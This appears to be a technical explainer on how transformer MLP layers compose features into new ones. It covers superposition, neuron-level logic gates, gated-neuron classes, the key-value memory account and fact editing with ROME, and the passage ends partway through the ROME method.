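# How MLP layers compose existing features into new ones

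## What an MLP layer does and what counts as a new feature

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most large language models today are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, often called feed-forward layers, transform the information at each position separately. In the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge", an attention layer can carry the information that the previous word was "Golden" to the position of "Gate", and an MLP layer can then combine the two into a meaning that neither word has alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how MLP layers do this. They examine a trained network's weights and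 internal activity to try to work out what it computes.

Every token position has a running vector that all the layers share, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. A layer takes a linear reading of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in; the stream itself does no processing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one block of the model as two additions:

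x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and every layer output so far. (Interpretability work often omits layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each layer, from these equations. Most of it folds into the neighbouring weights, but a scale factor that depends on the input remains.) Attention computes its weights over positions nonlinearly, but for any fixed weights its output is a linear function of the vectors at those positions. The MLP layers therefore do most of the nonlinear processing of a vector's content.

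### The layer as a sum over neurons

The plain MLP layer is

MLP(x) = W_out·φ(W_in·x + b)

The matrix W_in computes many linear functions of the input, the function φ acts on each result separately, and W_out maps the results back to a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, uses the ReLU as φ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its MLP layers have 2,048 hidden units and its residual stream has 512 dimensions, a four-to-one ratio that is still typical.

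Each hidden unit is a neuron. Call the i-th row of W_in its read vector r_i and the i-th column of W_out its write vector w_i. The formula then becomes

MLP(x) = Σ_i a_i(x)·w_i, with a_i(x) = φ(r_i·x + b_i)

Training fixes the write vectors, so the input determines only the activations a_i, which set how much of each write vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

Many current models use a gated layer instead:

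MLP(x) = W_down·(σ(W_gate·x) ⊙ W_up·x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The output is still a sum over neurons, with columns of W_down as write vectors, but each activation is now a product of two readings, a_i(x) = σ(g_i·x)·(u_i·x), where g_i and u_i are rows of W_gate and W_up. The formulas come from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). In SwiGLU, σ is z/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth function similar to the ReLU. To keep the parameter count the same despite the third matrix, Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048. Log-perplexity on held-out text still fell, from 1.677 with a plain ReLU layer to 1.636 with SwiGLU. A variant without σ, which only multiplies the two linear readings, reached 1.648, so multiplication alone works well as a nonlinearity. Shazeer had no explanation for the gains and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*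 (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

Mixture-of-experts models split the MLP layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write the output as the same sum of activations times write vectors, with each term also multiplied by a routing weight that is zero for every expert the token skips. They ranked neurons in six models by the size of these terms on text from different domains. The top 6.25% overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same domain and by 15–24% between domains. Each domain's top neurons were spread across several experts that also served other domains, so an expert is too coarse a unit for describing what the layer does.

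### Old features and new ones

Most of the field assumes that an activation vector is a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and it has a direction in activation space:

x = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

The number f_i measures how strongly the feature is present, and d_i is its direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text, even though the vector is a linear function of the feature values. It is less settled which properties count as features. They prefer to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

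There is good evidence that many features are single directions, but not all are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples that are, from film-review sentiment to the latitude of cities. It also gives counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models represent as a circle in a plane. Most methods for studying MLP layers require only that many features be directions.

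A linear map cannot create new features. Applying a matrix M to x gives f₁·(M·d₁) + f₂·(M·d₂) + …, which has the same feature values along different directions. Any value that can be read linearly from M·x can also be read linearly from x, with different coefficients.

No linear readout can compute the AND of two features f₁ and f₂ that are each 0 or 1 and have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ of length one. Such a readout has the form α·f₁ + β·f₂ + c. It must give 0 when both features are off, so c = 0, and 0 when only one is on, so α = β = 0. But then it also gives 0 when both are on, where the answer should be 1. The best linear approximation, ½f₁ + ½f₂ − ¼, is off by ¼ on every input. One ReLU neuron with read vector d₁ + d₂ and bias −1 gets all four cases right.

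| f₁ | f₂ | AND | Best linear readout | ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish two senses in which a feature can be present in the input. A feature is linearly separable if some plane divides the inputs that have it from those that lack it. The stricter condition is that a linear readout matches the feature's value to within a small error on every input. The AND of two bits is already present in the first sense, because the linear readout is above 0.5 exactly when both bits are on. Recovering the AND this way takes a threshold, however, which is a nonlinear step that something in the network has to carry out. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues prefer the stricter condition because features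 that meet it can serve as inputs to further computation, whereas two merely separable features may have an AND that no MLP layer can make even separable.

A new feature is one that is linearly readable in the stricter sense from a layer's output but not from its input. Once the AND is in the residual stream alongside f₁ and f₂, every other logical function of the two bits can be read linearly too. For example, OR is f₁ + f₂ − AND, and "exactly one of the two" is f₁ + f₂ − 2·AND.

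Whether a feature is new depends on the data and the choice of existing features, as well as on the layer. The argument above applies only if all four combinations of the two features occur. If the second feature never appears without the first, as "greyhound" never appears without "dog", their AND is the same as the second feature, and the layer doesn't have to compute it. The choice of features matters in a model trained on the board game Othello, where Lee and colleagues recount that linear readouts for "this piece is black" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while readouts for "this piece belongs to the player about to move" reached 99%. Ownership and whose turn it is together determine colour, but through an "exactly one of the two" rule, which no linear readout can compute.

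In this literature, "composition" can also mean that several features are present at the same time. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses the word this way when it describes the vector for a red square as the "red" direction plus the "square" direction. That sum represents both properties but contains no feature for their conjunction. A later neuron therefore cannot use a linear reading of it to pick out black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. It could do so if the code had one unit for each pair of colour and shape. Adding pair features is enough to recover a single property (red is red circle plus red square plus the other red shapes), but computing pair features from single properties takes a nonlinearity. Composition in the sense of building new features is this nonlinear step.

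### Why neurons and features come apart

The neuron in the AND example stands for one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. The overlap causes interference, since a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

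*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which the single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two bits. ReLU(h) returns the first bit and ReLU(−h) the second, with a mistake only when both are on. If each bit is independently on 1% of the time, this nonlinear readout accounts for about 99% of a bit's variance. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the bits are. The example also makes it less clear what counts as a new feature. A layer that only unpacked h into two clean bits would count as creating them, because it would make them linearly readable for the first time, even though its input already contained them. Unpacking an old feature and computing a new one both require a nonlinearity, and in a trained network it can be hard to tell which a neuron is doing.

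Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, using an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in real models.

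Even so, the neuron axes are special, because φ acts on one coordinate at a time. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because if you rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Rotating the inputs to φ, however, can change the result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, you get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes singled out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

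### Three basic tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates features that are not known in advance. It approximates an activation vector as a constant plus a few directions from a large learned dictionary, x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x)·d_i, and computes the values f_i with one linear map and a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i, which keeps most of them at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Researchers disagree about whether the results are the model's own features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of some 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger dictionaries they trained. This is encouraging, but they studied text-embedding models, not MLP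 layers. Shi and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. An SAE also describes a vector at only one place in the model, without showing how the layer produced it. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, are meant to show this.

Ablation tests whether a unit matters by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, then running the rest of the model and comparing the outputs. Zhang and colleagues rank this kind of evidence above the size of an activation, because a later layer may cancel a large activation. However, each unit requires another run of the model, and ablating units one at a time misleads when they work together. For example, when both bits are on, removing either input of the AND neuron takes its output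 from 1 to 0, and removing both does the same, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, at one particular input. For the plain layer it is Σ_i φ′(r_i·x + b_i)·w_i·r_iᵀ. With a ReLU, φ′ is 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for those that are off, so near a given input the layer is a linear map built from its active neurons. Derivatives give quick estimates of many ablations at once, but only to first order. For the AND neuron with both bits on, the estimated effect of removing both is −2, but the true effect is −1. With both bits off, every derivative is zero, although switching both on would make the neuron fire.

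### What a full account has to explain

The AND neuron reads d₁ + d₂ and computes a conjunction, and the result matters if some later layer reads along the neuron's write vector. An account of a real MLP layer has to explain what the layer reads, what it computes from that and what later layers use, for thousands of neurons and an unknown list of features. Shi and colleagues ask for much the same links between a representation, the transformation that produces it and the computation that depends on it.

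Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features linearly readable, as long as few features are active at once. A researcher who finds such an AND in a layer's output therefore needs to change it and observe the effect on later layers before concluding that training put it there or that anything downstream depends on it.

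## How one neuron combines the features it reads

A plain neuron weights each feature in the residual stream by the overlap between that feature's direction and the neuron's read vector. For two features f₁ and f₂ that are each 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron outputs ReLU(w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + b), and w₁, w₂ and b determine which logical function the neuron computes.

### Logic gates from one ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron can compute AND only if its bias is −1 or lower. It must output 0 whenever either feature is off, so b, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must all be zero or less. It must output 1 when both features are on, so w₁ + w₂ + b = 1. Since w₁ + b is at most zero, w₂ must be at least 1, and since w₂ + b is at most zero, b can't be higher than −1. At b = −1 both weights have to be exactly 1, which gives ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), the neuron from the previous section.

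A neuron can compute "f₁ but not f₂" without a bias, as ReLU(f₁ − f₂). The output is 1 when only f₁ is on. When both are on, f₂ cancels f₁, and when only f₂ is on, the sum is negative, so the output is 0 in both cases.

A single ReLU neuron cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the features is on. The weighted sum would have to be positive for each feature alone, and zero or less for both together and for neither. This is impossible because the sums for the first two cases and the sums for the last two have the same total, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. One AND neuron is still enough for a later layer to read XOR from the residual stream, as f₁ + f₂ − 2·ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). Two neurons with the same write vector also work, because ReLU(f₁ − f₂) + ReLU(f₂ − f₁) is 1 exactly when the features differ.

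| f₁ | f₂ | AND, ReLU | AND, GELU | f₁ but not f₂, ReLU | f₁ but not f₂, GELU | XOR (AND neuron plus residual stream) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All this assumes that each feature is either 0 or 1. If a feature can take larger values, it can activate the AND neuron on its own. For example, the neuron outputs 1 when f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 0, the same as when both features are 1.

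### What smooth nonlinearities change

GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2 and many other models, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16, where ReLU gives 1 and 0, so the outputs of the gates in the table change slightly with GELU. If the read weights and bias are four times as large and the write vector is a quarter as long, the GELU gates match the ReLU ones to within 0.0001. A GELU neuron can thus behave like a ReLU neuron, but training won't necessarily make it do so.

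GELU is curved near zero, so it combines features even without a bias. If f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1, ReLU(f₁ + f₂) gives 1 for either feature alone and 2 for both, which is their sum. GELU(f₁ + f₂) gives 0.84 for either alone and 1.95 for both, which is 0.27 more than the sum of the two separate outputs.

GELU also gives different outputs for some negative inputs, where ReLU turns them all into zero. For example, GELU turns −0.75 into −0.17 and −3 into −0.004. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, found a neuron that uses this negative range in Pythia 1.4B, a small open model. From 1,000 random pairs of tokens, they selected the ten pairs whose readings by the neuron differed most relative to how similar the inputs were. Most of the tokens in these pairs were function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the pairs, both readings were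 negative, but by different amounts.

### Gated neurons multiply

A gated neuron has a gate reading g and an up reading u, and its activation is σ(g)·u. In SwiGLU, this equals g·u times the factor 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.5 at g = 0, 0.73 at g = 1 and 0.95 at g = 3. At g = 3, the neuron is therefore close to multiplying its two readings, and its activation is about 8.6 when u = 3 and about −8.6 when u = −3. If either reading is 0, the activation is 0. The factor shrinks towards zero as g becomes more negative, so a gate reading of −3 and an up reading of 3 give only about −0.4.

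A gated neuron can compute a more robust AND by multiplying two features. For 0/1 features, σ(f₁)·f₂ is 0.73 when both are on and exactly 0 otherwise, and a longer write vector can make up for the 0.73. The output is still 0 when f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 0. The neuron can compute "f₁ but not f₂" as σ(f₁)·(f₁ − f₂). Neither formula needs a bias, which is useful because some gated models, such as the open model OLMo, have none (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). If the up reading includes a constant, one gated neuron can also compute XOR, as σ(f₁ + f₂)·(2 − f₁ − f₂).

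A ReLU neuron can only add its write vector to the stream, while a gated neuron can also subtract it just as strongly. Both signs of a gated neuron's activation are therefore meaningful, and they can occur on quite different texts. For this reason, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) lists the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units with separate descriptions.

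### One reading direction for each sign

With two read vectors, it is less obvious what a gated neuron responds to. An identity helps:

g·u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²)/4

The sum g + u is a linear reading of the residual stream along the neuron's row of W_up + W_gate. The difference g − u is, up to sign, a reading along W_up − W_gate. When the readings are 3 and 3, (g + u)²/4 supplies the whole product, 9, and (g − u)²/4 is zero. When they are 3 and −3, (g + u)²/4 is zero, and subtracting (g − u)²/4 gives the product, −9. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats W_up + W_gate as the neuron's effective reading direction when it activates positively, and W_up − W_gate when it activates negatively.

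The approximation holds only when the gate reading is large and positive, so that σ(g) is close to g, and the two readings are of similar size. In a bilinear layer, which drops σ, the identity is exact for every input. The similar sizes matter because the gradient of g·u is u·W_gate + g·W_up, which points along W_gate + W_up when both readings are 3. If g is 6 and u is 1.5, the product is still 9, but the gradient lies mostly along W_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the strong activations of 300 neurons from three layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B and found that the average gradient directions roughly matched the prediction. Strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common, and most neurons rarely had a negative gate reading.

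They also describe the two effective directions as nearly perpendicular, because W_up and W_gate are. But W_up and W_gate also need similar lengths, since the dot product of their sum and difference is |W_up|² − |W_gate|².

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports how much large gate readings contribute to a layer's output in models of 9 and 30 million parameters. Only 3–5% of gate readings exceeded 0.88, but they accounted for 49–55% of the squared activations. At 0.88 the factor on g·u is only 0.71, so the approximation isn't good even for some of these activations.

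The effective direction describes a neuron's strong activations but not the condition for firing. Readings of 6 and 0 have the same sum as readings of 3 and 3, but the neuron outputs 0 for the first pair and 8.6 for the second. Replacing the neuron with a detector for the sum alone would not preserve its AND behavior.

### What a neuron writes compared with what it reads

A neuron can compute a conjunction and still write the result along a direction the stream already uses. Gerstner and Schütze studied this in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. For each neuron, they took the cosine between the write vector and each of the two read vectors, and counted a pair as aligned if the cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. This gives six classes. Flipping the signs of the up and write vectors together leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so the sign matters only for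 the up–write cosine. The shares below come from their counts for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 neurons, and the examples are their case studies, all from its last few layers.

| Class | Up and write vectors | Gate and write vectors | Share of neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Aligned | 0.07% | Strengthens an existing prediction of "review" |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Not aligned | 34.7% | Strengthens "well", for example after "Oh" |
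| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | 0.24% | Weakens "again" where "meanwhile" or "instead" follows |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Not aligned | 3.5% | Promotes "these" (as in "these days") when the stream favours "today" or "nowadays" over it |
| Proportional change | Not aligned | Aligned | 6.8% | Promotes "when" in proportion to time-related content |
| Orthogonal output | Not aligned | Not aligned | 54.6% | Reads "here" and "therein", writes "there" |

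The mix of neuron types changes with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons, and half of those in layers 7–11, write along a direction they read. Over 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons, which dominate the early-middle layers of all 12 models tested. By the last layers, the median up–write cosine is negative in every model, and the few neurons that still write along a direction they read are often proportional change or depletion neurons. Unusually, 68% of the neurons in Yi-6B's first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, while the next layer has almost none. OLMo-1B also has an unusual band of conditional depletion neurons, which reaches 17% in layer 9 of 16.

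The classes differ in whether they make a new feature readable. Suppose the up vector reads f₁, the gate reads f₂, and the neuron writes their product exactly along f₁'s direction, d₁. The stream then holds f₁ + f₁·f₂ along d₁ and f₂ along d₂. No linear readout of these gives the AND, because it would have to ignore d₁ to return 0 when only f₁ is on, and ignore d₂ to return 0 when only f₂ is on. The neuron has made f₁ stronger when f₂ is also on, but has made f₁'s original value harder to read. An orthogonal output neuron, which writes the same product along a third direction, leaves f₁, f₂ and their AND all readable.

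Real conditional enrichment neurons fall between these two cases. A write vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the up vector has an orthogonal component 80% as long as the whole vector, so it can also write something new. Gerstner and Schütze find few cosines near 1 and conclude that these neurons add related information as well as repeating what they read. They illustrate this with a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". The 35% therefore includes neurons that do more than amplify. Most of the orthogonal output neurons also write slightly along or against the directions they read, and the cutoff of 0.5 divides continuous clusters. The "well" neuron counts as conditional only because its gate–write cosine, 0.41, is below that cutoff.

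In the case studies, a neuron's two read vectors often test for the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. The two vectors are close to perpendicular in most neurons, which suggests that they read unrelated features, but perpendicular vectors can also serve as two separate tests for one concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine of 0.71 to (1, 1). A neuron that used (1, 0) twice would activate strongly across half the plane, whereas the perpendicular pair needs both coordinates to be positive. One OLMo neuron tests for cities in this way. If the gate reading is high but the up reading is not, the neuron promotes related meanings that aren't cities, which would suit a sentence where "Paris" stands for the French government.

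Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add associated facts about a subject and that depletion neurons remove content that isn't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet run the ablations that would test this, and they acknowledge choosing neurons they expected to be interpretable. The pattern may be specific to gated models, since in GPT-2, which has plain GELU layers, depletion-type neurons are mostly in the early layers. That comparison draws on *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which classified neurons mainly by their write vectors. It defines "prediction neurons" as those that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens and "suppression neurons" as those that lower it. Such output-based roles cover under 1% of the neurons in OLMo-7B.

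### Single neurons that detect phrases

A phrase like "social security" means something that neither word means alone, so two-word phrases are an obvious place to look for AND neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched the Pythia models for neurons that fire on one of 21 such phrases but not when either word appears without the other. They found many that separated these cases almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its strongest examples were also misleading, because 16 of the top 20 in 10 billion tokens of text were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

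The weights look like those of AND gates. Neurons in the early layers have large read vectors and large negative biases, as the construction above requires, though Gurnee and colleagues derived the pattern from a model of superposition. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) reported neurons specialised for particular two- and three-token sequences, with more of them in larger models.

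Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a broader test on newer models. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, they looked for the neuron in the first six layers that best distinguished texts containing the phrase from texts containing only one of its words. In Gemma 3 4B, ranking texts by the activation of the best neuron in a layer put a text with the phrase above one without it 85–89% of the time on average. But the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly never contained the phrase. It did for 0.6% of the phrases in Qwen 3 4B, and for 20.1% when the neurons came from the routed experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons. So a single neuron in a dense model is often useful for detecting a phrase, but it rarely responds most strongly to that phrase.

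Some neurons seem to respond to a general type of combination. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to describe neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and the agents described one as a detector of brand names that fuse two words. Such a description summarises the texts that activate the neuron. It doesn't establish that the neuron itself joins the two words, since an earlier layer may already have done so.

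### What the weights leave open

Weights show how a neuron would respond to any combination of features, but not which combinations occur. If f₁ and f₂ are never active together, a neuron with the weights of an AND gate never detects the pair, and all its activity comes from something else. Under superposition, many other features can contribute to that activity. With f₁ on and f₂ off, three unrelated active features that each overlap the read vector by 0.3 bring the neuron's output to 0.9, almost the full value. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* says that a main obstacle to reading a network from its weights is that each neuron contributes to several features, and which ones depends on the context.

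In OLMo's "again" neuron, for example, the gate and up vectors point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.72), so on random inputs the two readings would usually have opposite signs, making the activation negative. On real text, however, the neuron often activates positively. Its strongest negative activations have no evident connection with "again", and Gerstner and Schütze suspect that they arise because unrelated features happen to overlap with the neuron's read vectors.

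Its weak activations complicate the label further, because the neuron can then do enrichment even though its weights classify it as a depletion neuron. After a word like "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate reading is slightly negative and the up reading is positive, so the activation is slightly negative. The write vector points away from "again", so subtracting a little of it makes "again" more likely.

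Descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations have the same limitation. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts for each of two neurons and asked it which neuron another excerpt belonged to. It was noticeably less accurate when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations than when they came from the strongest ones, which suggests that weaker activations mix more meanings.

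Weak responses to negative gate readings can still be important, at least in some neurons. Kong and colleagues set negative gate readings to zero, leaving positive ones unchanged, in 1% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They chose the neurons whose readings on real text were furthest from a bell curve. When they instead chose the neurons closest to a bell curve, they had to change about 35% of them in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen to damage next-token prediction as much. Only the 1% intervention sharply reduced the models' preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. On eight tests of other abilities, Llama's error rate rose by about 4 percentage points with the 1% intervention and 11 with the larger one. Making the same change in a random 1% of neurons harmed prediction far less, so negative readings matter much more in some neurons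 than in others. Kong and colleagues could identify those neurons only by running text through the model.

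## The account of MLP layers as key-value memories

The most influential account of MLP layers came from running text through a model and recording which neurons fire. It treats each neuron as an entry in a memory, with the read vector as the key and the write vector as the value. The key matches some pattern in the text, and the value makes certain next words more likely. The layer's output, Σ_i a_i(x)·w_i, is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key matches the input.

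*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the idea that MLP layers are key-value memories to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what these memories contain in a trained model. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers still often describe MLP layers in these terms.

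Earlier "neural memory" designs pass the key readings through a softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to 1, so one strong match suppresses the rest. An MLP layer applies φ to each reading separately, so any number of memories can be strongly active together. Gated neurons fit the key-value account less neatly because they have two read vectors. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) takes the gate reading as the key. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) takes the up reading as the key and treats the gate as an adjustment to its strength.

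### What triggers the keys and what the values promote

Geva and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They drew ten keys at random from each layer. For each key, they computed its activation on every prefix of every training sentence and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65–80% of the prefixes. In layers 1–9, most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. For example, one key in the first layer fired on prefixes ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more patterns concerned meaning. One key in the last layer, for example, fired on text about television shows.

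A shared last word can have more than one meaning. In the layer 5 example that Geva and colleagues annotate in full, most fragments end in "press", but some are about pressing a button and others about journalists. A key like this mostly matches a spelling, so other neurons would have to separate the two senses.

To read a value as words, they multiplied it by the output embedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each word. They then checked whether the highest-scoring word was the one that followed the key's top fragment. It was for almost no neurons in layers 1–10 and for up to 3.5% in the layers above, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Keys and values are therefore clearly related in the upper layers, but the words don't match for most neurons. In one of the better cases, the highest-scoring word for a value in layer 15 is "each", which was the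 next word in 68% of its key's top 50 fragments.

This method assumes that a vector written in an early layer has the same meaning at the output. Geva and colleagues suggest that the early layers may use a different space. It's also possible that many early values have little direct effect on the next word and matter mainly because later layers read them.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for themes among a value's top 30 words instead of a single prediction. If e is a word's output embedding, adding a_i·w_i to the stream multiplies that word's probability by exp(a_i·(e·w_i)), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The value therefore determines which words gain most, and the activation determines how much they gain. The top words for one GPT-2 value include "drinks",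 "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model, annotators could assign 55% of the top words to a theme, compared with 23% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. The results for random vectors show how easily people find themes in lists of words.

They also tested whether the values have the effects their words suggest. They picked ten GPT-2 values that promote harmless words and held their activations at a high level. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, this cut the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. In a larger GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model, words usually reached the top of the ranking because a few strong values pushed them up, and lost first place because other words overtook them. The last layers were an exception, where values pushed words strongly both up and down.

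### When many values add up

A single value rarely determines which word the layer's summed output ranks highest. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input activated 10–50% of a layer's neurons. In every layer, the top word of the summed output differed from the top word of every individual value in at least 68% of 4,000 examples. When a value did share the output's top word, the word was often very common, such as "the", or the text was only a few tokens long.

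The outputs that Geva and colleagues (2020) call compositional need not contain a new feature. Even if no neuron has detected a combination of features, the sum of the neurons' values can have a top word that none of the individual values has. Suppose one value adds 3 to the score of "dog", 2 to "cat" and 0 to "fish", and another adds 0, 2 and 3 to the same words. The top word is "dog" for the first value and "fish" for the second, but their sum adds 3, 4 and 3, so its top word is "cat".

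Summed outputs are also harder to interpret as words than individual values. Excluding themes made up of function words and punctuation, only 12% of the top words from GPT-2's layer outputs fit a theme that annotators could identify, compared with 20% in the Wikipedia model. Geva and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that combinations of values may have new meanings, which an analysis of one value at a time would miss.

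### Editing facts in the weights

If MLP layers are memories, we should be able to find a fact in them and change it. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) used an attribution method to find neurons linked to particular facts. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The tests used fill-in-the-blank prompts and did not show how the neurons interact.

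Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first asked where a fact enters the model's computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" as normal. The second run adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, so the model no longer predicts the answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores chosen internal vectors from the first, to measure how much of the answer's probability returns. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject as the model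 processes its last token.

They then tested this by overwriting facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME uses a different kind of key from Geva and colleagues. The key k is the whole vector of neuron activations in one layer, and W_out is a linear memory that turns k into an output. To make the layer output a chosen vector v* for a subject with key k*, ROME replaces W_out with

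W_out + Λ·(C⁻¹·k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W_out·k*)/(k*ᵀ·C⁻¹·k*)

Here C is the average of k·kᵀ over ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. For another key k, the output changes by Λ times k*ᵀ·C⁻¹·k, and the factor C⁻¹ helps limit this change for keys that are common in ordinary text. A separate optimisation finds v*, a layer output that makes the model give the new answer.

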